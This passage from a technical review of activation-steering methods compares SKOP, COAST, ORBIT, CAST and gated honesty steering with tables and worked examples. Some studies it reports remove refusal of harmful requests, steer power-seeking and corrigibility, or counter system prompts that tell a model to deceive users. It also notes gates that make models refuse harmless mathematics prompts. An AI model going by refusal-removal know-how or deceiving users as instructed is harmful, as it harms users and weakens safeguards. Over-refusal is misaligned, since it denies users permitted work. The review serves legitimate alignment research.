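The calibration set contains 4,000 examples, with 1,000 each from GSM8K, a set of general instructions, a test of physical common sense and a reading test. Processing them takes less than five minutes on one GPU, and the resulting matrices Σ can be reused for every target behaviour. The benefit levelled off at about 1,000 examples, and projection based on only 250 still preserved much more ability than steering without projection. AlphaSteer needed far more examples, probably because it has to cover 4,096 dimensions with one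 activation per prompt, whereas SKOP gets a key from every token and each head's keys have only 128 dimensions.

The content of the calibration set mattered somewhat more. The table shows Llama's average score on four tests of general ability after steering towards truthfulness.

| Calibration set | Average ability score |
|---|---|
| All four sources | 55.5 |
| Instructions only | 52.4 |
| Mathematics only | 51.1 |
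| Common sense only | 47.8 |
| Reading only | 42.7 |
| No projection | 26.6 |
| Unsteered model | 59.6 |

SKOP does not strictly guarantee that steering leaves attention intact. It uses the same projector for every text, although each text has different keys, whereas a robot controller recalculates its Jacobian in every new pose. Some leakage also remains by design, because the projection ignores 10% of Σ and is not applied to every head. At a steering strength of 4, the share of cases in which the focus set lost at least 10 points of attention fell from 31% to 10% on calibration texts and from 29% to 13% on power-seeking prompts, which were not in the calibration set.

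### Results on two models

Luo and colleagues tested SKOP on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with four target behaviours: truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to be modified). GPT-4o rated responses for the last three on a scale from 1 to 4. The truthfulness score is the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. The ability score averages results on a science exam, a common-sense test, a test of following detailed instructions, and GSM8K.

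| | Llama: power-seeking | Llama: truthfulness | Llama: ability | Gemma: power-seeking | Gemma: truthfulness | Gemma: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 1.62 | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 1.93 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 2.25 | 74.8 | 50.0 |
| SADI | 2.58 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 2.24 | 77.4 | 41.8 |
| Angular Steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 1.95 | 68.1 | 45.8 |

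According to the paper's summary, SKOP reduces the loss of ability by a factor of 5 to 7 and retains over 95% of query steering's efficacy. The averages in the table give a factor of about 8 for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma. The efficacy figure is largely accurate for Llama, where SKOP achieved 94% to 111% of query steering's improvement over the unsteered model, depending on the behaviour.

The result for Gemma is less certain. SKOP scored higher on power-seeking than query steering did, which is odd because SKOP removes part of the same vector. In a separate test of SKOP's settings, steering without projection scored 2.61 on the same behaviour. Relative to that score, SKOP kept only 64% of the improvement.

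SADI, which adapts its steering to each prompt, was more effective than SKOP on three of the four behaviours in Llama, but lowered ability scores by about 10 points more. Angular Steering, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, was less effective than SKOP and reduced ability more. SKOP also did well on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. With SKOP, Llama's accuracy was 84.2%, almost the same as with query steering.

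The other methods might do less damage in normal use than in these tests. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise the target behaviour, regardless of the effect on other abilities, and for methods that steer heads, they steered every head. Torop and colleagues steered only selected heads, and for three of the behaviours they limited the strength so that no more than 3% of answers became incoherent. But SKOP preserved more ability than plain query steering at every strength tested on Llama, so its advantage over that method doesn't depend on the choice of strength.

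### Whether the projection makes the difference

SKOP might work simply because it weakens the steering in the most sensitive heads. Luo and colleagues tested this on Llama at a steering strength of 4, measuring ability as the average score on GSM8K and the common-sense test.

| Steering in the 20% riskiest heads | Truthfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Full vector, shortened to the length SKOP leaves | 64.5 | 36.4 |
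| None | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Vector projected by SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Unsteered model | 46.1 | 72.9 |

Shortening the vector recovered little ability, so the direction of the removed part matters more than its length. SKOP also preserved more ability than leaving these heads unsteered. It is unclear why steering them would help, and the 6-point difference could be chance, since the GSM8K score comes from only 100 problems.

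They also steered only the riskiest heads, using either the part of the vector that SKOP keeps or the part it removes. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss of ability. The removed part produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. These results suggest that the movement of attention from focus to tail causes much of the damage, and they are better evidence for this than the earlier correlation.

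But it is hard to reconcile with the failure of full protection. Most tokens are in the tail, so the differences between focus and tail keys include much of the general variation among keys. A projection that removes 90% of those differences should therefore also remove many of the directions that steering seemed to depend on. SKOP leaves four fifths of the heads unprojected, which could explain its overall efficacy, but not the 88% in the heads it does project. The paper doesn't test the more complete projection on those same heads, which would be the direct comparison.

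### Longer texts

To test longer texts, Luo and colleagues hid a fact in filler of up to 16,000 tokens and asked Llama to find it while steering the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks. The results are percentages.

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used quotation marks, query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| Used quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |
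| Found the fact, unsteered | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Found the fact, query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Found the fact, SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |

At 1,000 tokens, SKOP was slightly less effective than query steering, and there was almost no damage to prevent. At 16,000 tokens, it was better on both measures, so in long texts the loss of attention seems to weaken the steering as well as the model's ability to find facts. With SKOP, the model still found the fact about 10 points less often than it did without steering. The test covered only one model and one formatting instruction.

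### What the focus set contains

A token that receives a lot of attention doesn't necessarily carry much information. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that about 46% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B give at least 80% of their attention, on average, to the first token of the text, which is usually a marker with little meaning of its own. In such a head, the focus set may contain only the first token, leaving the token with the answer in the tail.

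Protecting the first token could still be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that attending to it lets a head do almost nothing when it has nothing to contribute, which stops different tokens' information from blurring together. Steering that moves attention off the first token may activate heads that should be idle. Some of SKOP's benefit could come from preventing this rather than from keeping attention on informative words. The SKOP paper doesn't analyse the first token separately, so it is unclear how much each effect contributes.

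### Steering the residual stream

SKOP relies on the fact that query steering changes attention scores through a single term. A vector added to the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and feed-forward input together, so there is no single term to correct. Luo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Attention may also matter much less there. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added refusal vectors to the residual stream of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Holding every attention weight at its unsteered level reduced the steering effect by only 9% on average, while doing the same to the value vectors reduced it by 64%. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing the information that tokens pass on, rather than which tokens receive attention. Protecting attention completely would weaken steering only slightly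 in this case, the opposite of the result for query steering. But it might not prevent much damage either, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the effect on other abilities.

The result for refusal doesn't hold for every task. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a similar experiment on looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times. On questions that required eight steps, a model called Ouro answered 251 of 256 correctly with steering and none without it. Copying only the attention weights from the steered run into an unsteered run produced 248 correct answers. In another model, the same procedure raised accuracy from 39% to 62%, well short of the 99.7% with full steering. Attention probably matters more in these tasks than in refusal because the model has to find the right item in the text at each step, which refusing a request doesn't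 require.

Residual-stream steering can also divert attention as a side effect. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one prompt, a request for a cake recipe, in Gemma-2-2B. After they added a steering vector to every token, three of the eight heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the request and attended mainly to the first token. SKOP's measure could miss this kind of damage because, if the first token is in the focus set, moving attention to it from the tail increases the focus set's share.

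## Weighing side effects and steering several behaviours together

A projection allows no change in protected directions and any change in the others, so someone has to choose a cutoff between them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns a penalty to each direction. Its method, COAST, looks for the change with the smallest penalty that steers the model far enough. Like SKOP, COAST applies to every prompt, but it limits side effects without ruling any out.

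### The cheapest change that reaches the target

Let δ be the change to an activation. The penalty for this change is δᵀMδ, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text. This equals the average of (h·δ)², so the penalty is large when δ lies along directions in which ordinary activations are large.

Suppose the steering has to move the activation by an amount a along the target direction v, so that v·δ = a. At the cheapest such δ, no small adjustment that keeps v·δ fixed can lower the cost. This requires the gradient of the cost, 2Mδ, to be parallel to v. So Mδ is a multiple of v, δ is a multiple of M⁻¹v, and the condition v·δ = a fixes the multiple:

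δ = aM⁻¹v / (vᵀM⁻¹v)

This is the weighted inverse from torque-controlled robot arms, with vᵀ as the Jacobian and the second-moment matrix in place of the inertia matrix.

Suppose M is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, v = (1, 1), and the required movement is 1. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of v, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and a side effect of 9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. A strict projection that protects the first coordinate gives (0, 1), with a side effect of 1. The formula gives (0.1, 0.9), with a side effect of 0.9. Compared with the projection, moving slightly in the first coordinate adds 0.09 to the side effect but removes 0.19 from the second coordinate's contribution, because side effects grow with the square of the movement.

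The full method also keeps the activation's length fixed, which changes the solution to

δ = −(M + λI)⁻¹(λh + ½μv)

where the two conditions determine λ and μ. This is a multiple of M⁻¹v only when λ = 0, meaning that the length condition has no effect. Otherwise the direction of the change also depends on h.

With the length fixed, the possible activations form a sphere. If the target direction v is the north pole, the required alignment with v sets a latitude. Slerp, a simpler method, rotates the activation straight north until it reaches that latitude. COAST starts from the point Slerp reaches and moves along the latitude to reduce the side-effect penalty. Nguyen and colleagues prove that following this path to its end reaches the point with the lowest penalty, but they take only one step in their experiments. At their step size, that step removes roughly 60% of the change along the most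 heavily penalised direction, but less than 1% along a direction penalised a hundredth as much.

### COAST compared with plain rotation

Nguyen and colleagues estimated M from 100,000 tokens of web text at each point where they intervened. They tried to remove refusal from four models. They measured efficacy as the share of harmful requests the model answered, and ability as average accuracy on six tests of 100 questions each. They report accuracy up to 20% higher than with vector addition at the same efficacy, and efficacy up to 30% higher than with Angular Steering.

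Slerp is the more informative comparison, because it is COAST without the costs. The table gives percentages averaged over all steering strengths.

| | Efficacy, Slerp | Efficacy, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

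Weighting the costs therefore made almost no difference. Averaging over strengths may hide a larger benefit at some of them, but most of the advantage over vector addition must come from something that Slerp and COAST share. The reason may be that both keep the length fixed, or that both scale the required alignment to each token's existing alignment with v. If a token's alignment is 0.2, they can move it only within the range −0.2 to 0.2. This is enough to remove or reverse refusal, and it leaves tokens unrelated to refusal almost unchanged, whereas vector addition shifts every token equally.

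In Qwen2.5-14B, δᵀMδ correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of the six tests. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that δᵀMδ predicts damage, but the correlation comes from varying the steering strength, which raises δᵀMδ whatever M is. The length of δ might predict accuracy just as well.

### Whether variance measures importance

M describes how large activations usually are along each direction (their variance, if they average to zero), but predicting side effects requires knowing how strongly the model's output responds to a change along that direction. Nguyen and colleagues justify M by treating each activation as a sum of features, so that M gives more weight to features that occur often or strongly. M therefore gives little weight to disturbing a feature that web text rarely activates, even if that feature matters for safety.

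Other work suggests that variance is a poor measure of a direction's importance. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early layer, yet the output's sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was about the same for all 768. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that the eight directions with the most variance affected the output one-fifth as much as random directions did. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the direction that determines the predicted token lies 73 to 82 degrees from the main axes of variance at the final layer.

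If so, COAST could move changes to where they do more harm. The table shows the actual harm from each change in the earlier example under three assumptions about how much the two coordinates matter.

| Change | Weights 9 and 1, as in M | Equal weights | Weights 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Strict: (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Weighted: (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.82 | 7.3 |

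With equal weights, ordinary steering is best. With the weights reversed, the change that is supposed to do the least damage does almost three times as much as ordinary steering.

Xu and colleagues attribute lost coherence to strong steering pushing activations out of their natural region. This implies the opposite penalties, with smaller ones for changes along high-variance directions, because the region is widest there and such changes are less unusual. Using M⁻¹ as the penalty matrix makes δ proportional to Mv, which gives (0.9, 0.1) in the example.

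The problem may be milder where COAST intervenes, just after the model normalises its activations. In Pythia-160M, a small model studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one direction accounted for about 93% of the variance in several middle layers, but no direction accounted for more than 6% after the final normalisation. However, COAST becomes more like Slerp as the variance becomes more even, so normalisation would also limit what the weighting can achieve.

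The formula works equally well with a matrix that measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. FisherEdit made a similar substitution for weight edits and improved specificity by a few points. Nguyen and colleagues allow for other matrices but tested only this one.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

*LEACE* (2023) solved an earlier least-change problem, which was to erase a concept from a model's activations while altering them as little as possible. Afterwards, no linear predictor can detect the concept better than a constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept, let d be the difference between the average activations with and without it, Σ the covariance matrix and h̄ the overall average. The formula is then

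h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)] d

If Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, d = (1, 1) and h̄ is zero, LEACE subtracts (0.1h₁ + 0.9h₂) times (1, 1) from h. The weights 0.1 and 0.9 are the same as in COAST's solution, but LEACE uses them to measure how much of the concept is present, then changes the activation along d. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary removal of a direction is the special case in which activations average zero and Σ is the identity matrix.

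LEACE's guarantee covers the erased concept, and the method protects everything else only by keeping the total change small. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later variant, SPLINCE, that also preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen task label. This comes closer to readout protection.

### Why several steering vectors interfere

A chatbot used for therapy should be warm without being sycophantic (agreeing with everything the user believes). Steering it requires two vectors, and vectors for related traits often point in similar directions. Suppose the warmth vector is (1, 0) and the sycophancy vector is (0.8, 0.6), both of length one. Adding the first and subtracting the second gives (0.2, −0.6). This raises the component along warmth by only 0.2 and lowers the component along sycophancy by the same amount, because each vector cancels most of the other's effect.

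Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, set each trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. They add (t − u·h)u to an activation h, where u is the trait's vector and t is the intended level, so every activation ends up with the same component along u. But setting a second trait can then undo the first. In the table, the activation starts at (0, 0), and the intended levels are 1 for warmth and 0 for sycophancy.

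| Method | Final activation | Warmth | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set warmth, then sycophancy | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Set sycophancy, then warmth | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Solve for both together | (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 |

Adjusting two traits one after the other brings the second to its target level but disturbs the first. Solving for both together brings both to their targets, but it requires a larger change, and the size of that change grows without limit as the two traits' vectors become parallel.

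### Setting traits in separate coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues remove the dependence on order by writing each activation as

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where r is at right angles to both trait vectors. They then set z₁ and z₂ instead of the components u₁·h and u₂·h. Replacing z₁ leaves z₂ unchanged, and the reverse is also true, so the two operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. The method also leaves r unchanged.

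The trait vectors still point in similar directions. In the example, setting z₁ to 1 and z₂ to 0 gives the activation (1, 0) whichever is set first, and (1, 0) still has a component of 0.8 along the sycophancy vector. Any later layer that detects sycophancy along that vector will respond to this component. The new coordinates make no difference to plain addition, because adding to z₁ is the same as adding a multiple of u₁.

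The main experiments used multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. A trait's score was the difference between the model's raw scores for the answer that showed the trait and the one that didn't. Ogasawara and colleagues measured interference as how much one trait's score varied as they changed the steering strength of the other, and range as how far they could move a trait's score while holding the other trait at its low or high setting. Both measures are averaged over ten pairings of related traits in Llama 2 7B, whose vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 (1 would mean parallel).

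| | Adding vectors | Setting levels | Setting levels in separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference, trait steered first | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Interference, trait steered second | 1.51 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Range, other trait low | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, other trait high | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |

Setting levels instead of adding vectors produced most of the improvement. Separate coordinates made interference independent of order but didn't reduce it overall, since 0.98 and 0.36 average 0.67.

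The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On Qwen3-8B, setting levels in separate coordinates gave a larger range than addition when the other trait was low (0.69 against 0.54) but a smaller one when it was high (0.38 against 0.62). When GPT-5-mini rated Llama's written answers from 0 to 10, the ranges were 2.2 and 3.3 with separate coordinates and 1.9 and 2.8 with addition. Setting levels without separate coordinates barely affected the written answers (0.1 and 0.2), although that method had done well on multiple choice. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

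### ORBIT: one rotation for several traits

ORBIT, from Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, steers several traits with a single rotation. For each trait, it takes the difference-in-means vector and the main direction in which the paired differences vary around it. Together, these directions from all the traits span a joint subspace. For each token, ORBIT then does the following:

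1. Measure the activation's component along each trait vector. If it is negative, the trait's weight is the size of that component. Otherwise the weight is zero.
2. Add the trait vectors together using these weights to get a target direction. If all the weights are zero, leave the token alone.
3. Rotate the part of the activation inside the joint subspace until it points in the target direction, keeping its length and the rest of the activation unchanged.
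4. Optionally, add a "boost" along each trait's own directions, using the same weights.

Suppose two trait vectors are at right angles and a token's components along them are −0.3 and −0.1. The weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and the rotation changes the components to those same values. If the components are instead −0.3 and 0.4, only the first trait has a weight. The algorithm as printed then changes the components to 0.5 and 0, which removes the second trait's component even though it needed no correction. The paper also mentions rotating within a single trait's plane in such cases, which would avoid this.

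Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) and on tones of voice, such as cautious or concise. GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 0 to 10. The table shows average ratings when the researchers steered three traits at once.

| | Unsteered | Adding vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Personality, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
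| Personality, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Tone, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Tone, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Tone, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

ORBIT was clearly better on personality traits and about equal on tones. Averages can also hide a behaviour that gets worse. Steering three tones together in Llama-3.2-3B lowered the weakest one by about a point on average, both with ORBIT and with addition. ORBIT did better at raising one tone while suppressing another. In the same model, it raised the casual rating from 1.5 to 8.2 and lowered the expert rating from 7.3 to 1.4, although coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

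General abilities changed little. On six tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop was four points, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 85%.

The boost seems to matter more than the rotation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average rating across pairs of personality traits was 2.1 without steering, 2.4 with rotation alone and 3.5 with the boost. Since the boost is a form of vector addition, much of ORBIT's advantage may come from applying it at every layer and only to tokens whose activations point away from a trait.

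### No fixed order of priority

Unlike a robot controller, neither method ranks its targets by priority. Ogasawara and colleagues treat all traits equally and prove that the order of the traits doesn't matter, so the order can't express a priority. ORBIT gives the most weight to whichever trait a token conflicts with most, so the balance shifts from token to token. With either method, a developer couldn't specify that honesty must never be reduced for the sake of friendliness.

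In the warmth example, a ranked controller would first set warmth to 1, then reduce sycophancy using only movements that leave warmth unchanged, such as (0, −1). It would reach (1, −1.33), the same point as solving for both together. If a limit on the size of the change kept it from reaching that point, it would still meet the warmth target but miss the sycophancy target.

Ghasemi and colleagues tried something close to this. They rotated for one trait, then kept only the part of the next rotation that was perpendicular to the first trait's plane. This raised empathy from 6.8 to between 7.3 and 7.6, depending on which trait came first, and left sycophancy at about 2. ORBIT reached 8.8 on empathy and 3.4 on sycophancy. But this is weak evidence against ranking, because the paper's scores are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is an average of only about 16 answers.

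### Independent directions and dependent behaviours

Even perfectly separate coordinates don't guarantee separate behaviours. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards warmth and away from sycophancy, and measured the percentage of multiple-choice answers that showed each trait.

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, adding vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
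| Both, setting levels in separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The steering was supposed to make the model warmer. Separate coordinates recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some of their examples show both traits. They had tried to prevent this by writing answers to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth while keeping the substance the same. But the length of an answer still predicted its warmth, so the warmth vector may partly represent length.

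Better examples might not be enough, because later layers can combine directions that are separate at the steered layer. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features. Steering one concept's feature had the intended effect, but it also significantly shifted unrelated concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

A model may also have too few dimensions for every concept's direction to be at right angles to all the others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where changing one always affects at least one of the others. For these reasons, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats the angle between two behaviours' vectors as separate from the effect of steering one on the other, and measures that effect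 directly.

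## Honesty steering applied only to selected tokens

Most of the methods so far try to find a steering direction that does less damage. Gating keeps the same direction but applies it only to selected prompts or tokens. This makes it a form of input protection, but its errors differ from AlphaSteer's. AlphaSteer applies a little of the intervention to many ordinary prompts, whereas a gate leaves most of them unchanged and applies the full intervention to the few it misclassifies.

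### CAST: one decision per prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST (conditional activation steering) to make a model refuse only certain kinds of request. It uses a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt to act on:

h′ = h + gλv

Here g is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. CAST checks the condition by computing the cosine similarity between the activation and the part of it that lies along c. If c is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), that part is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, CAST would steer. An activation of (−3, −4) also scores 0.6, so the test gives the same result for an activation and its exact opposite.

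To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt and took the main direction of variation. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. The search also determined whether to steer above or below the threshold, since this differs between models. CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds v at every later step.

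The test covered seven models, with 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused by each of three models.

| | Hermes 2 Pro | Zephyr | Qwen 1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused, unsteered | 19.3 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Harmful refused, vector on every prompt | 98.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Harmful refused, CAST | 83.3 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Harmless refused, unsteered | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
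| Harmless refused, vector on every prompt | 91.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Harmless refused, CAST | 2.4 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

Across all seven models, CAST refused between 1.8% and 6.8% of the harmless prompts. These rates may be slightly too high because the test counted any reply containing words such as "violence" or "consequences" as a refusal.

### Why CAST failed at mathematics

CAST, a threshold method, scored zero on both mathematics tests for all three models in AlphaSteer's comparison. Sheng and colleagues conclude that CAST misclassified the problems as malicious prompts and made the models refuse them.

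CAST's results don't contradict this. Lee and colleagues didn't test mathematics, and their harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless prompts they used to set up the gate. The low refusal rates therefore show that the gate recognises harmless prompts similar to those used to set it up. A mathematics problem resembles neither the harmful nor the harmless set-up prompts, and the set-up doesn't determine which side of the threshold it falls on. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of side effects, also chooses CAST's settings by how well they separate harmful from harmless validation prompts, so it could have the same gap.

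Another of Sheng and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the original ones. CAST's score on AlpacaEval's general instructions fell from 50 to between 25 and 31. If every steered answer lost and every other answer tied, the gate would have triggered on roughly 40% to 50% of the prompts. Yet CAST tried to answer nearly as many of XSTest's harmless questions that sound unsafe as the unsteered models did.

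Poor settings may be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is highly sensitive to layer and threshold, and they published no settings for harmful requests on any of the three models that Sheng and colleagues used. They also note that averaging over all tokens could introduce a bias related to prompt length. Such a bias would fit the pattern, since XSTest questions are short and mathematics problems are usually longer, but neither paper tests for it.

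When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used CAST to reduce toxic language, the gate often failed to trigger. Most prompts received no steering, so toxicity fell only slightly and raising the steering strength couldn't help. CAST left MMLU scores intact on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered them on the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

### Learning an honesty direction and a boundary

A gate can also turn steering on or off for each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested two rules for doing this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They wanted to make a model honest even when its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, tells it to deceive the user.

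The training data consisted of 50 scenarios in which the model made a mistake and the affected user asks about it. In one scenario, the model missed a security flaw while reviewing code. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model wrote a reply under each prompt, and the researchers averaged its activations over the reply's tokens.

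They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard classifier that computes w·h + b and predicts "honest" if the result is positive. Dividing w by its length gives the honesty direction u. An activation's component along u, p = u·h, measures how honest it looks, and the classifier's boundary lies at

m = −b / ‖w‖

On Llama, u was nearly parallel to the ordinary difference in means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. The advantage of logistic regression is that it also gives the boundary.

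### Three rules for changing the activation

Suppose honest replies have an average component of 4 along u, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dishonest replies average 0, and the boundary is at 2.

**Uniform steering** adds the same vector to every token:

h′ = h + λDu

where D is the gap between the two averages, here 4. At a strength of 1, a token at 0 moves to 4 and a token already at 4 moves to 8.

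**Steering to a target** acts only if p is below m. It moves the component to a fixed value t:

h′ = h + (t − p)u, where t = μ + λσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for honest replies. At a strength of 1, t is 4.5, so a token at 0 moves to 4.5 and a token at 4 stays at 4.

**Mirroring** also acts only below the boundary, but the size of the change depends on the distance from it:

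h′ = h + 2λ(m − p)u

At a strength of 1, a token at 0 moves to 4, as far above the boundary as it was below. The correction works like the linear score in AlphaSteer, except that it can't become negative. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a related method, Householder pseudo-rotation, which reflects activations across a boundary through the origin and so keeps their length the same.

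Herbster and colleagues used much higher strengths than 1. They chose the layer and strength that gave the most honest answers while keeping a judge's rating of the writing at 90% or more of its normal level. They chose layer 26 of 80 for all three methods, with strengths of 4 for uniform steering, 36 for the target rule and 4 for mirroring. The table shows the example with these strengths.

| Component along u before steering | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
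|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest token: 0 | 16 | 22 | 16 |
| Neutral token just below the boundary: 1.8 | 17.8 | 22 | 3.4 |
| Honest token: 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

All three rules push the dishonest token far beyond the honest average. The target of 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole replies, which usually vary less than single tokens do. None of the rules includes feedback on whether the correction had the intended effect.

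### Results on Llama-3.3-70B

The main external test of honesty was MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. A judge model also rated honesty from 0 to 100 in 112 new scenarios, similar to those used in training, where the system prompt told the model to deceive. With an honest system prompt instead, the unsteered model scored 93. On AlpacaEval, a win rate of 0.5 means the steered model performs as well as the unsteered model.

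| | MASK honesty (%) | Honesty in new scenarios | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.6 | 24 | 82.2 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 77.1 | 75 | about 69 | about 0.09 |
| Target | 81.2 | 77 | 65.8 | about 0.09 |
| Mirror | 75.5 | 62 | 78.9 | about 0.42 |

On MASK, the three rules scored within six points of one another, but their side effects differed greatly. Mirroring preserved most of the model's ability but produced a smaller gain in honesty in the new scenarios. Despite its gate, the target rule did as much damage as uniform steering on AlpacaEval and slightly more on MMLU.

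The judge's ratings of the writing did not reveal this. They were between 87 and 89 for all three rules, compared with 95 for the honest model, but they came from replies in the honesty scenarios, where steering was supposed to act. Testing for false triggers requires prompts that need no steering.

Much of the gain in honesty came from steering the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, honesty in the new scenarios was between 38 and 42 for all three rules. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the deceptive instructions before the model starts to answer. A gate that started steering only after detecting signs of dishonesty in the reply would not have this effect.

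### Neutral text on the wrong side

The target rule failed because the tokens in ordinary answers to AlpacaEval and MMLU questions often lay below or close to the honesty boundary, and the rule treated those below it as dishonest. The classifier had learned only from replies that admitted or concealed a mistake, so nothing in its training required it to place neutral text on the honest side. CAST's gate probably failed on mathematics for the same reason.

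The two gated rules select the same tokens, so they differ in damage only because their corrections differ in size. In the example, the target rule moves the neutral token by 20.2, more than the 16 that uniform steering adds. Mirroring moves it by only 1.6, because the token is close to the boundary, where mirroring's correction shrinks to zero. Mirroring would move neutral text far below the boundary much more.

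Lowering the boundary to 1 in the example would leave the neutral token unsteered, but it would also miss a mildly dishonest token at 1.5. The honest and dishonest activations partly overlap on Llama, so no boundary avoids both errors completely. Including neutral text when setting the boundary should help, but this again requires a calibration set, and the result depends on what that set covers.

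The failure depended on the model and the behaviour:

- On Qwen3.6-27B, the target rule changed MMLU by only about 0.6 points when steering towards honesty.
- When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion, the target rule lowered MMLU by 4 points and uniform steering by about 7. Mirroring left it almost unchanged.
- When they steered Llama away from toxic language, the target rule's AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 at every strength. Uniform steering's win rate was 0.06 at the strength that worked best.

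Gating can be less effective than uniform steering. In the honesty scenarios on Qwen, uniform steering raised the score from 31 to 80, while the target rule raised it to 66 and mirroring to 54.

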